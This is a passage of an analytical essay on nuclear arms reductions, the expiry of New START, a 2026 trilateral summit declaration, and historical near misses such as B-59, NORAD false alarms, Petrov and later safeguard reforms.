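Treaties alone cannot explain the reductions, because large cuts came before any treaty required them. The US stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 by the mid-1980s, according to figures the government later declassified, though no agreement limited warheads in those years. The armed forces had given up many weapons they no longer found useful, such as nuclear anti-aircraft missiles. The steepest drop in the US stockpile was from 19,008 in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I in July 1991, but it did not enter into force until December 1994.

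The main cause of that drop was a set of parallel withdrawals made without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles, and take tactical weapons off its surface ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

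They could move so quickly because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many of the short-range missiles in Germany could now hit only countries that were no longer enemies. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also made Western governments worry about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart. States in an assurance game fear being the only one to disarm, but that fear had also shrunk because a state that gave up nuclear artillery now lost little even if its rival cheated.

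The end of the Cold War explains the timing of most of the cuts, but it does not explain the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell. A year before signing it, they had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but the talks broke down over American missile defence. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

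That exchange counts against the claim that humanity responds only when great powers gain, because a leader who cared only about his country's advantage over its rival would have found the deal hard to accept. But it does not refute the claim, because Gorbachev gave up more missiles in order to remove a serious threat to his own country. The American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not reach the United States.

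Anti-nuclear movements contributed less directly. The mass protests of the early 1980s did not stop NATO from deploying those American missiles in 1983. But Reagan's 1981 proposal to eliminate the whole class was partly a response to the protesters. Many officials had expected the Soviet Union to refuse, yet the proposal later became the basis of the treaty. Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev also worked with Western campaigners, and in 1986 they let an American environmental group put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. It's hard to say how much of this would have mattered under another Soviet leader.

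Money is another possible reason arsenals shrank. Russian warheads had shorter working lives than American ones, so Russia had to keep replacing them, and in the 1990s it was close to bankrupt. It would probably have ended up with far fewer usable weapons whatever it signed. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that critics of the treaty made a similar argument, that Russia was likely to cut its forces with or without it. But expense does not seem to stop governments that think they need a weapon. The United States is still building its Sentinel missile, although it is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned, according to Kristensen and Korda.

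The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, as saying its limits "placed the brakes" on any Russian build-up. It also notes that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them. She and the critics could both be right about different years. In the 1990s, Russia was poor and its arsenal was shrinking anyway. By the 2020s it was replacing old missiles with new ones that could carry more warheads, so a cap on deployed warheads had more to restrain.

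START I also made its reductions harder to undo than the 1991 withdrawals. The two sides had to destroy missiles, silos and bombers, which take years to rebuild, and inspectors checked the work. Nobody inspected the tactical weapons. Russia has said it cut them by three-quarters, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate it still has 1,794, but other governments have no agreed way to check either figure.

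This evidence suggests that the end of the rivalry was the largest cause of the reductions, and that treaties mainly made them more predictable and durable. That is an achievement, but it is limited evidence that rivals will disarm because a weapon endangers humanity, since the biggest cuts came when the countries involved had largely stopped being rivals.

### Why an 83% cut need not mean 83% less risk

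A warhead count treats all warheads as equal. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's total with those of the 1950s, because today's forces are "vastly more capable". One reason is accuracy. For a small, hardened target such as a missile silo, a standard approximation of the chance that one warhead destroys it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Here r is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the target, and c is the distance from the aim point within which half of all warheads land. Suppose r is 200 metres. If c is 400 metres, one warhead has a 16% chance of destroying the target, and a planner who wants a 90% chance needs 14 of them, assuming that their errors are independent. If better guidance reduces c to 100 metres, a single warhead has a 94% chance. The planner can then use one warhead instead of 14, a cut of 93%, and be slightly more certain of destroying the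 target.

Greater accuracy can also replace explosive power. Since r grows with the cube root of the yield, halving c raises P as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Accuracy matters much less against a city, where a miss of a few hundred metres would save few people.

The usable stockpile still has a combined yield equal to more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, or about 14 for each warhead, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Trump's estimate of how many nuclear weapons a country needs is far below even McNamara's 400. He told Fox News in November 2026, "You only need about ten," but added that deep cuts would be hard for him.

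Beyond some number, more warheads would mostly hit places that earlier ones had already ruined. Suppose the first 400 to hit a country did 90% of the maximum possible damage. An attacker that cut its arsenal from 30,000 warheads to 5,000 could still do nearly all of the maximum damage. Cuts of this size would therefore reduce the harm from an all-out war by a much smaller percentage than they reduced the number of warheads.

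The probability of war depends on things other than the number of warheads, including how quickly they can be fired. Dismantling every retired warhead would lower the world's inventory by 20% but leave the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, which matter most for the risk of a launch by mistake. SIPRI thinks China and India may now occasionally put a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, which would increase readiness without increasing the total.

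The warhead count could also understate how much the risk fell. The shells and short-range missiles withdrawn from front-line units after 1991 were probably among the weapons most likely to be used early in a war or obtained by unauthorized people, so withdrawing them may have reduced the risk by more than their share of the arsenal suggests. The 83% fall in warheads is compatible with either a large or a modest reduction in risk.

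### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had already stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia formally suspended its part in the verification system in 2023.

In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's main limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a better one. His officials objected that New START covered neither Russia's tactical weapons nor China.

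China refused to join talks, saying the two countries with far larger arsenals should make cuts first. SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now. But China is adding warheads faster than any other country, and by the end of the decade it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either the United States or Russia. Kristensen and Korda think China's recent deployments are meant to make its forces better able to retaliate after an attack. American planners may still see hundreds of new silos as a threat.

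A third large arsenal makes the bargaining harder. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on equality with the United States. No treaty could satisfy both demands while China kept any warheads, because the United States would need more than Russia to match the two combined. The United States has not adopted that combined target, but American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's new deployments. A deal would require at least one of the three to accept a smaller force than it wants, or to base its total on what it needs to deter an attack rather than on the others' totals.

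No rapid buildup has followed so far. In February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The large increase in Russian tactical weapons that American officials predicted in 2020 has not happened either. But both countries could expand quickly by loading some of their many stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Gottemoeller warned the US Senate that Russia might do this faster than the United States. Without the treaty's declarations, each side knows less about what the other is doing. SIPRI expects both to deploy more warheads in the years ahead.

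Smaller nuclear powers are moving in the same direction. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal. Both governments have stopped publishing figures on their arsenals. By the end of 2025, 99 states had signed or joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had done so.

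### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, at the first summit of the three countries with the largest arsenals. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits on weapons and no timetable for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

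The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. The NPT's five recognised nuclear-armed states repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts the promised dialogue, which has no date, venue or agenda, with the nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987.

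In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball makes the more specific criticism that the Shenzhen declaration omitted the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which the 2022 statement had at least named. Regular dialogue among the five recognised nuclear states since 2010 has also produced no tangible results on disarmament.

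China may have softened its position. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that before the summit Xi repeated China's call to abolish nuclear weapons over time, but not its usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. According to Trump, China has asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. An omission and a second-hand remark are thin evidence of a new policy, and by December the three countries had still not begun negotiating limits.

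Kimball proposes that the five states freeze their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to load more warheads onto their existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze on launchers, as they did for SALT I. Checking the warheads would require inspections like those that ended with New START. China would also have to accept having 620 warheads to the United States' 3,700 and Russia's 4,400, at least until the two larger powers made cuts.

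## Case records: how close the near misses came

Near misses are events that could have led to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not. Participants, journalists and historians have described dozens of them since 1945. Few people doubt that most of these events took place, but people disagree about how much more would have had to go wrong before a weapon exploded.

### How historians reconstruct a near miss

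The story of a near miss usually starts with a participant who talks to a journalist or writes a memoir. Historians then look for other witnesses and for documents, which can take decades. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 may have ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Two months later, the commanders of the four submarines on that mission drafted a report for Moscow that left the incident out. The incident stayed secret until 1995, when a Russian journalist published an account based on interviews with one of B-59's officers. The National Security Archive (2022), a private research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has since translated the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the officer who is supposed to have calmed the captain down. Russia still keeps its documents on the operation secret.

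American incidents tend to become public faster, though the early accounts are not always accurate. When a computer in Colorado reported a Soviet missile attack in November 1979, the story was in the newspapers within days. Officials told the New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify anyone senior, and some of the alert measures did not become public for months.

Witnesses and official accounts can also disagree. Britain's nuclear bombers stayed below the highest readiness on 27 October 1962, according to official accounts, but crew members unanimously remember spending several hours that afternoon ready to take off within five minutes. Chatham House could not establish why this happened or why the aircraft then stood down.

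The record is very uneven between countries. Bennett finds good evidence that leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons in 12 crises, and American leaders were among them in 11. They may have considered it more often than others, but American archives are also much more open. Outsiders' knowledge of Israel's deliberations in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war comes largely from the testimony of two people who have since died. Chatham House lists no cases that began in France, China or North Korea, and warns that the known cases may be only the visible part of "a much larger iceberg". It adds that Britain and the United States should not look worse merely because they disclose more.

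### Two surveys and their definitions

Chatham House describes 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. Tertrais looked at several dozen crises and technical incidents and found that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The two surveys cover many of the same events, so most of the disagreement must come from different standards for what counts as close.

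| Survey | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Cases in which someone contemplated nuclear use and misjudgement nearly led to it | 13 cases, with individual judgement often decisive |
| Tertrais | Whether events that others have called close really were | None truly close, and people in charge nearly always careful |
| Bennett | Crises in which leaders proposed, studied or prepared for nuclear use, plus false alarms and losses of control | 12 crises and 13 potential accidents or unauthorised uses |

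Bennett uses a broad definition of contemplating nuclear use so as not to miss any cases. It includes ordering nuclear forces onto higher alert in a crisis, even if only to protect them from attack. Chatham House leaves out the 1961 Berlin crisis because the two sides were knowingly hedging against each other, not misreading each other. Only two of Bennett's 12 crises, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973, are also on the Chatham House list.

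The 1973 case can support opposite conclusions. A former aide said that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and that she refused. It is alarming that a senior minister proposed readying a nuclear weapon in the middle of a war. But Meir, who had the authority to decide, refused at the first step, and Dayan was proposing a demonstration, with no plan to attack anyone.

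Another of the 13 cases is weaker evidence of a near miss than it looks. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had agreed on a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. In November 1962, after his arrest, the signal came. The British intelligence officer in Moscow guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and decided not to tell London, although he was supposed to. Penkovsky's CIA handler received the same signal and did report it. The CIA responded by making further checks, during which the Soviets caught an American diplomat and expelled him. Following the procedure was embarrassing, but it brought nobody noticeably closer to war, so the British officer's disobedience does not seem to have prevented one.

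A better measure of closeness is how many safeguards would still have had to fail. Suppose three remain, and each fails independently one time in ten. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand. But if a crisis makes everyone expect an attack, so that each safeguard fails half the time, the chance rises to one in eight. The same false alarm can therefore be much more dangerous during a crisis.

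### The submarine B-59, 1962

Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one nuclear torpedo according to the National Security Archive, or three according to Chatham House. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes and planned to force submarines to the surface with small explosive charges. Washington explained the signal to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said that nobody had passed this on to them (National Security Archive, 2012). A retired American captain who took part in the hunt acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarines. The submarines were not built for tropical waters, and their crews were short of fresh water and suffering badly from the heat.

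The popular version of what happened on 27 October comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit. In his account, translated by the National Security Archive, charges were exploding around the submarine and it had no contact with Moscow, so the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and chose to surface instead.

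According to later testimony, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. By Arkhipov's account, American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing more than 300 shells past the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky, dazzled and convinced that he was under attack, ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

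If this is right, the crew would still have had to receive the order, prepare the torpedo and fire it. Chatham House reports that a launch from B-59 required three senior officers to agree. The captains' spoken instructions allowed them to fire if an American attack holed the hull, which had not happened. Podvig (2025) describes Soviet control of nuclear weapons as centralised from the beginning, when specialised crews from the weapons industry assembled the first bombs. But Moscow could not control a submerged submarine that was out of radio contact, so the remaining safeguards all depended on exhausted men who thought they might already be at war.

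The evidence that Savitsky gave the order is good but indirect. Orlov and Ketov were not on the conning tower, nor were two other officers from B-59 who support the story. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 talk he avoided discussing nuclear weapons almost entirely and did not mention his own role. He said only that a commander in Savitsky's position could have dived instinctively and believed he was at war. Arkhipov was defending the navy's reputation against the press, so he had a strong reason to play the incident down.

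This is probably the closest of the five cases here. Even Gavin (2020), who thinks in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, accepts that the crisis itself posed one. A nuclear explosion among American warships would have come on the worst day of the crisis, though it would not have made general war certain. Earlier that day an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over Soviet territory, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles that a pilot could physically fire on his own.

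### The American false warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon, and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed the attack.

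The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software was simulating an attack during a computer test, and the simulated data somehow got into the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced.

On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of zeros in routine messages about the number of missiles launched. The messages therefore showed 2 and then 200 missiles coming from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The fault returned three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that technicians could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests.

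The best-known story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Chatham House dates it to June 1980 and gives the first figure as 220. June seems more likely, and the popular story probably merges the two incidents. Figures made up of twos and zeros fit the June chip fault, whereas a later National Security Archive release reports that the November screens showed 1,400 missiles. That release also quotes Odom describing the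 Pentagon's conference call of 3 June as "eerie".

Several safeguards remained in each case. The false data came from computers that combined and passed on warnings, and the officers on duty stopped each alarm by comparing that data with what the satellites and radars themselves were showing, as they were meant to. If they had not, senior commanders would have held further conference calls, and only the president could have ordered retaliation. Officers also cross-checked a warning on 3 October 1979, when a radar reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, so the duty officer did not escalate (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). In his memo about that night, published by the National Security Archive (1979), Odom describes listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system"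 and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

These incidents are the best evidence for Tertrais's view. But there were at least five false warnings in just over eight months, counting a minor one on 28 May 1980. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of complacency about them. Brown told Carter that another false alert was possible and that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan replies that the same fault during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test could have had a much worse result. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that American plans to fire before Soviet missiles landed had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way.

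Neither side could be sure how the other would react to its precautions. Reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet warning officers saw American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert. An official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering another officer's shift at the control centre, had to report the warning to his superiors immediately. He reported it as a false alarm because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and the system could not find the trails that real missiles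 would leave. He then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. Petrov later suggested that the satellite had picked up reflected sunlight.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov's fame as the man who saved the world exaggerates what he prevented. On the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's command centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. He is certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missile would have left its silo until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

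A later Chatham House analysis agrees that the likely danger was a preliminary command, which would have opened the chain of control so that a launch order could pass through it. This would have removed one safeguard but left others in place. Nobody can know how the higher levels would have judged the data on their own, because it reached them with Petrov's verdict attached. Podvig still calls Petrov's actions commendable, and Podvig's account depends partly on Soviet leaders following their own policy of waiting for explosions when they thought they might lose their command posts by waiting.

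Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, including one disguised as an exercise. Chatham House cites speculation in Soviet cables about an American strike, and indications that the chief of the General Staff had moved to a wartime bunker. But he reportedly moved there on 2 November, five days before the exercise began, and the cables described an alert at American bases that never took place. Some historians who have used Warsaw Pact records doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack. The evidence that some people in the Soviet system were worried is stronger than the evidence that anyone with authority to launch was close to doing so.

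### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, much as the American signalling procedure had not reached the submarine commanders in 1962. The rocket resembled a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea, and the alarm went up the chain of command. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects Russia's president to the military command.

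Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The system worked as it should, although a slower assessment would have used up much of the time available. Several other safeguards were still in place. Yeltsin and his commanders would have had to decide to retaliate against a single object, with no wider attack to confirm the warning, at a time when relations with the United States were fairly good. Chatham House lists the case as a "bolt from the blue", an alarm outside any crisis.

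The dispute is mainly about the briefcase. Yeltsin's remark is the best-known evidence that he was considering a decision, but he made it during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to appear in command. An activated briefcase also shows only that the president was being consulted. A lost message caused a warning to reach the president of a nuclear-armed state, which is serious, but the claim that Russia nearly launched needs much stronger evidence than anyone has published.

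### India's accidental missile, 2022

Nobody fired a weapon in the false alarms described so far, but on 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, came down about 124 kilometres inside the country, near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

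Once the missile was in the air, every remaining safeguard was in Pakistan. Its air force tracked the flight, and its leaders could see only one missile, no supporting attack and no crisis that would explain an attack. Nuclear war would have required Pakistan to mistake the accident for an attack and strike back, and both sides to keep escalating. By that measure the event was further from nuclear use than the B-59 incident. But the missile did not hit an airliner, a crowded town or a military base, which made restraint easier for Pakistan, and India had no control over that after the launch.

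Outsiders know much less about this case than about the American ones. India and Pakistan have published few details of what their leaders said to each other or thought during the two days of Indian silence. Some reports claimed that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike before deciding that something was wrong with the launch. If so, one fewer safeguard remained than the public statements suggest.

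### Luck and working safeguards

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas reviews research on the limits of controlling nuclear crises and says that people have failed to learn from them. He argues that historians and officials leave out luck when they treat the absence of nuclear war as proof of good control. He cites France as an acute example of overconfidence. The 13 cases he and his co-authors collected for Chatham House include none from France, although they mention that in May 1981 the new president, François Mitterrand, left the launch codes at home in the previous day's suit. When a state discloses few near misses, its officials and the public can easily come to believe that few have happened.

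The natural reply is that when a safeguard works as designed, that is not luck. Engineers expect parts to fail, so they add backups. When a NORAD computer reported missiles that no satellite detected, officers trusted the satellite data, which was there to catch such errors.

One way to separate luck from effective safeguards is to change something the safeguards did not control and ask whether the result would have been the same. Most of the American false alarms pass this test in peacetime, since any competent officer would have checked the sensors. The B-59 incident fails it, because Arkhipov was aboard only because the brigade's chief of staff had to travel on one of the four submarines, and nobody had arranged for a signalling officer to block the stairs. Petrov's case falls in between, since he was on duty only because he was covering a shift, but there were several levels of command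 above him.

Armed forces select and train people for judgement, so Tertrais can reasonably credit the system, and not only luck, with some of the officers' caution. The system deserves no such credit when officers had to break the rules to be cautious, but that happened in fewer of the famous cases than one might think. Arkhipov, for example, argued for doing what the instructions required, since nobody had holed the submarine's hull.

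Nuclear strategy also relies on some loss of control. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that could not rationally choose nuclear war can still frighten its opponent by letting a crisis grow until neither side fully controls what happens. The threat would be empty if control were perfect. Schelling nevertheless thought that decisions, not accidents, cause nuclear wars, and he expected leaders to become more careful as war came closer.

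Kennedy and Khrushchev became more careful in 1962, and Katzenstein argues that their shared dread of an accidental war pushed them to settle. This gives Schelling's view some support, but the leaders' caution did not reach Savitsky, who was out of contact and did not know whether war had started. Katzenstein sees luck at work because organisations spread the power to cause a disaster among people leaders cannot see. Safeguards explain why most false alarms ended harmlessly, but luck played a larger part in the few events that combined a crisis, a weapon ready to fire and poor communications.

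### Crises since 2022

In the war in Ukraine and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, nuclear-armed states deliberately took military risks. In late 2022 American officials took seriously the possibility that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Katzenstein notes that Russia announced plans in March 2023 to station such weapons in Belarus, and that the United States reportedly installed radiation sensors in Ukraine a month later. Russia did not detonate a nuclear weapon, but it will probably be decades before anyone can read whether its leaders were bluffing or came much closer to using one.

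In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft, and Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. On the last day Pakistan reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, though its defence minister denied this. There is no good public evidence that either side prepared a nuclear weapon for use.

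The fighting does not refute either survey. Tertrais could point out that both governments limited their attacks and accepted a ceasefire. Chatham House had already included two crises between India and Pakistan, in 1999 and 2001–02, and could fairly say that the danger has returned in a more violent form. The most important change for false alarms is the combination of conventional attacks and short warning times. In May 2025 India used BrahMos missiles, the type it had fired by accident three years earlier. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country's armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether one of them was carrying a nuclear warhead.

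## Institutional records: what changed after the near misses

Checking whether repairs promptly followed a near miss is one way to tell skill from luck. The dates need checking too, because governments had already planned some reforms before the incidents later credited with prompting them.

### Two theories of dangerous organisations

High-reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features the theory predicts they will have: backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, a culture of safety, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. If nuclear forces work this way, repairs should follow warnings fairly quickly and the same fault should not return.

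Normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed in 1984, predicts accidents in any system that is both complex, so that its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons and added that organisations have trouble learning because secrecy keeps information from people who could use it and fear of blame encourages people to hide mistakes. In *Limits of safety*, his summary of this research, he also warns that extra safety devices often create hidden "common-mode" failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

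Common-mode failures can make redundant checks much less reliable. Suppose two checks each miss an error one time in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss it one time in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 900. A third check on the same supply would only improve it to about one in 1,000.

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory can each explain almost any near miss afterwards, because something failed and something else prevented disaster. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and that safety must be studied across the whole system. That caution applies to nuclear forces, because a missile that reliably launches within minutes is not necessarily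 safe. Dates and repeated faults are harder to explain away with either theory.

| Warning | Response | Delay | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline in operation, August 1963 | 10 months | No link to isolated units such as the submarine B-59 |
| Study of unauthorised use, October 1958 | Order for coded locks on NATO weapons, June 1962 | 3 years 8 months | No outside code needed for Minuteman missiles until 1977 |
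| Bomber crash at Goldsboro, January 1961 | End of airborne alert, January 1968 | 7 years, and several more crashes | Armed bombers on runway alert until 1991 |
| The same crash | First bomb with modern electrical safety, 1977 | 16 years | Older weapons on alert bombers until 1990 |
| Test data in the warning system, November 1979 | Separate test facility, September 1980 | Under 11 months | Inadequate computers still in use in 1985 |
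| Faulty chip, June 1980 | New message checks, by October 1980 | 4 months | Plans for launching on warning |
| Soviet submarine missile launches, March 1980 | Launch notification agreement, May 1988 | 8 years | Other countries' rockets |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Joint warning centre agreed, June 2000 | 5 years to sign | The centre never opened |
| Indian missile launch, March 2022 | Three officers dismissed, August 2022 | 5 months | No agreed notice of cruise missile tests |

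### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess from two contradictory letters what Moscow wanted. The two governments signed the hotline agreement less than eight months after the crisis. Steven Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it their first bilateral arms control agreement.

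The idea of a hotline was older than the crisis. Miller traces it to 1958. According to an official American history printed with the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States proposed faster communication between leaders in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did so in July. Both proposals were part of draft treaties on general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme. That December, after the crisis, the United States proposed a link as a separate measure, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. The crisis seems to have persuaded them to adopt a small, useful measure without waiting for agreement on everything else.

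The first hotline was a pair of teleprinters joined by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The two governments later added satellite links, fax and email. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages, and the United States used the line to explain its fleet's movements. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to warn of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by sending the fleet closer to Syria.

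The hotline fits high-reliability theory fairly well, but it fixed only part of what had gone wrong. It connected leaders, so it would not have helped the captain of B-59, who could not reach even his own headquarters. It may also fail when leaders need it most. Miller quotes a 1991 assessment by the strategist Desmond Ball that the line was "not designed to survive or function in a war environment". Chatham House warns that the hotline's popular image gives people the illusion that vital communication will be possible in a crisis.

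### Coded locks

Locks were added to nuclear weapons out of fear of what might happen, not in response to any single accident. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a study of accidental and unauthorised detonation that Fred Iklé wrote for the research organisation RAND in October 1958. In 1960 the congressional committee on atomic energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study locks. Committee members then inspected NATO bases and recommended electronic devices to improve custody and control of the weapons, according to a committee record at the National Security Archive.

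In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. An attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims: to stop a single deranged person, to meet the legal requirement of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and to make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter troops, but could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group had seized. He expected technicians to finish the work by August 1964.

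Wiesner also assured Kennedy that the locks need not make the weapons slower to use. Commanders at any level could hold the codes, and in an emergency the American officer guarding a weapon could have its code too. This made the locks easier for the armed forces to accept, but meant that installing them did not guarantee much central control.

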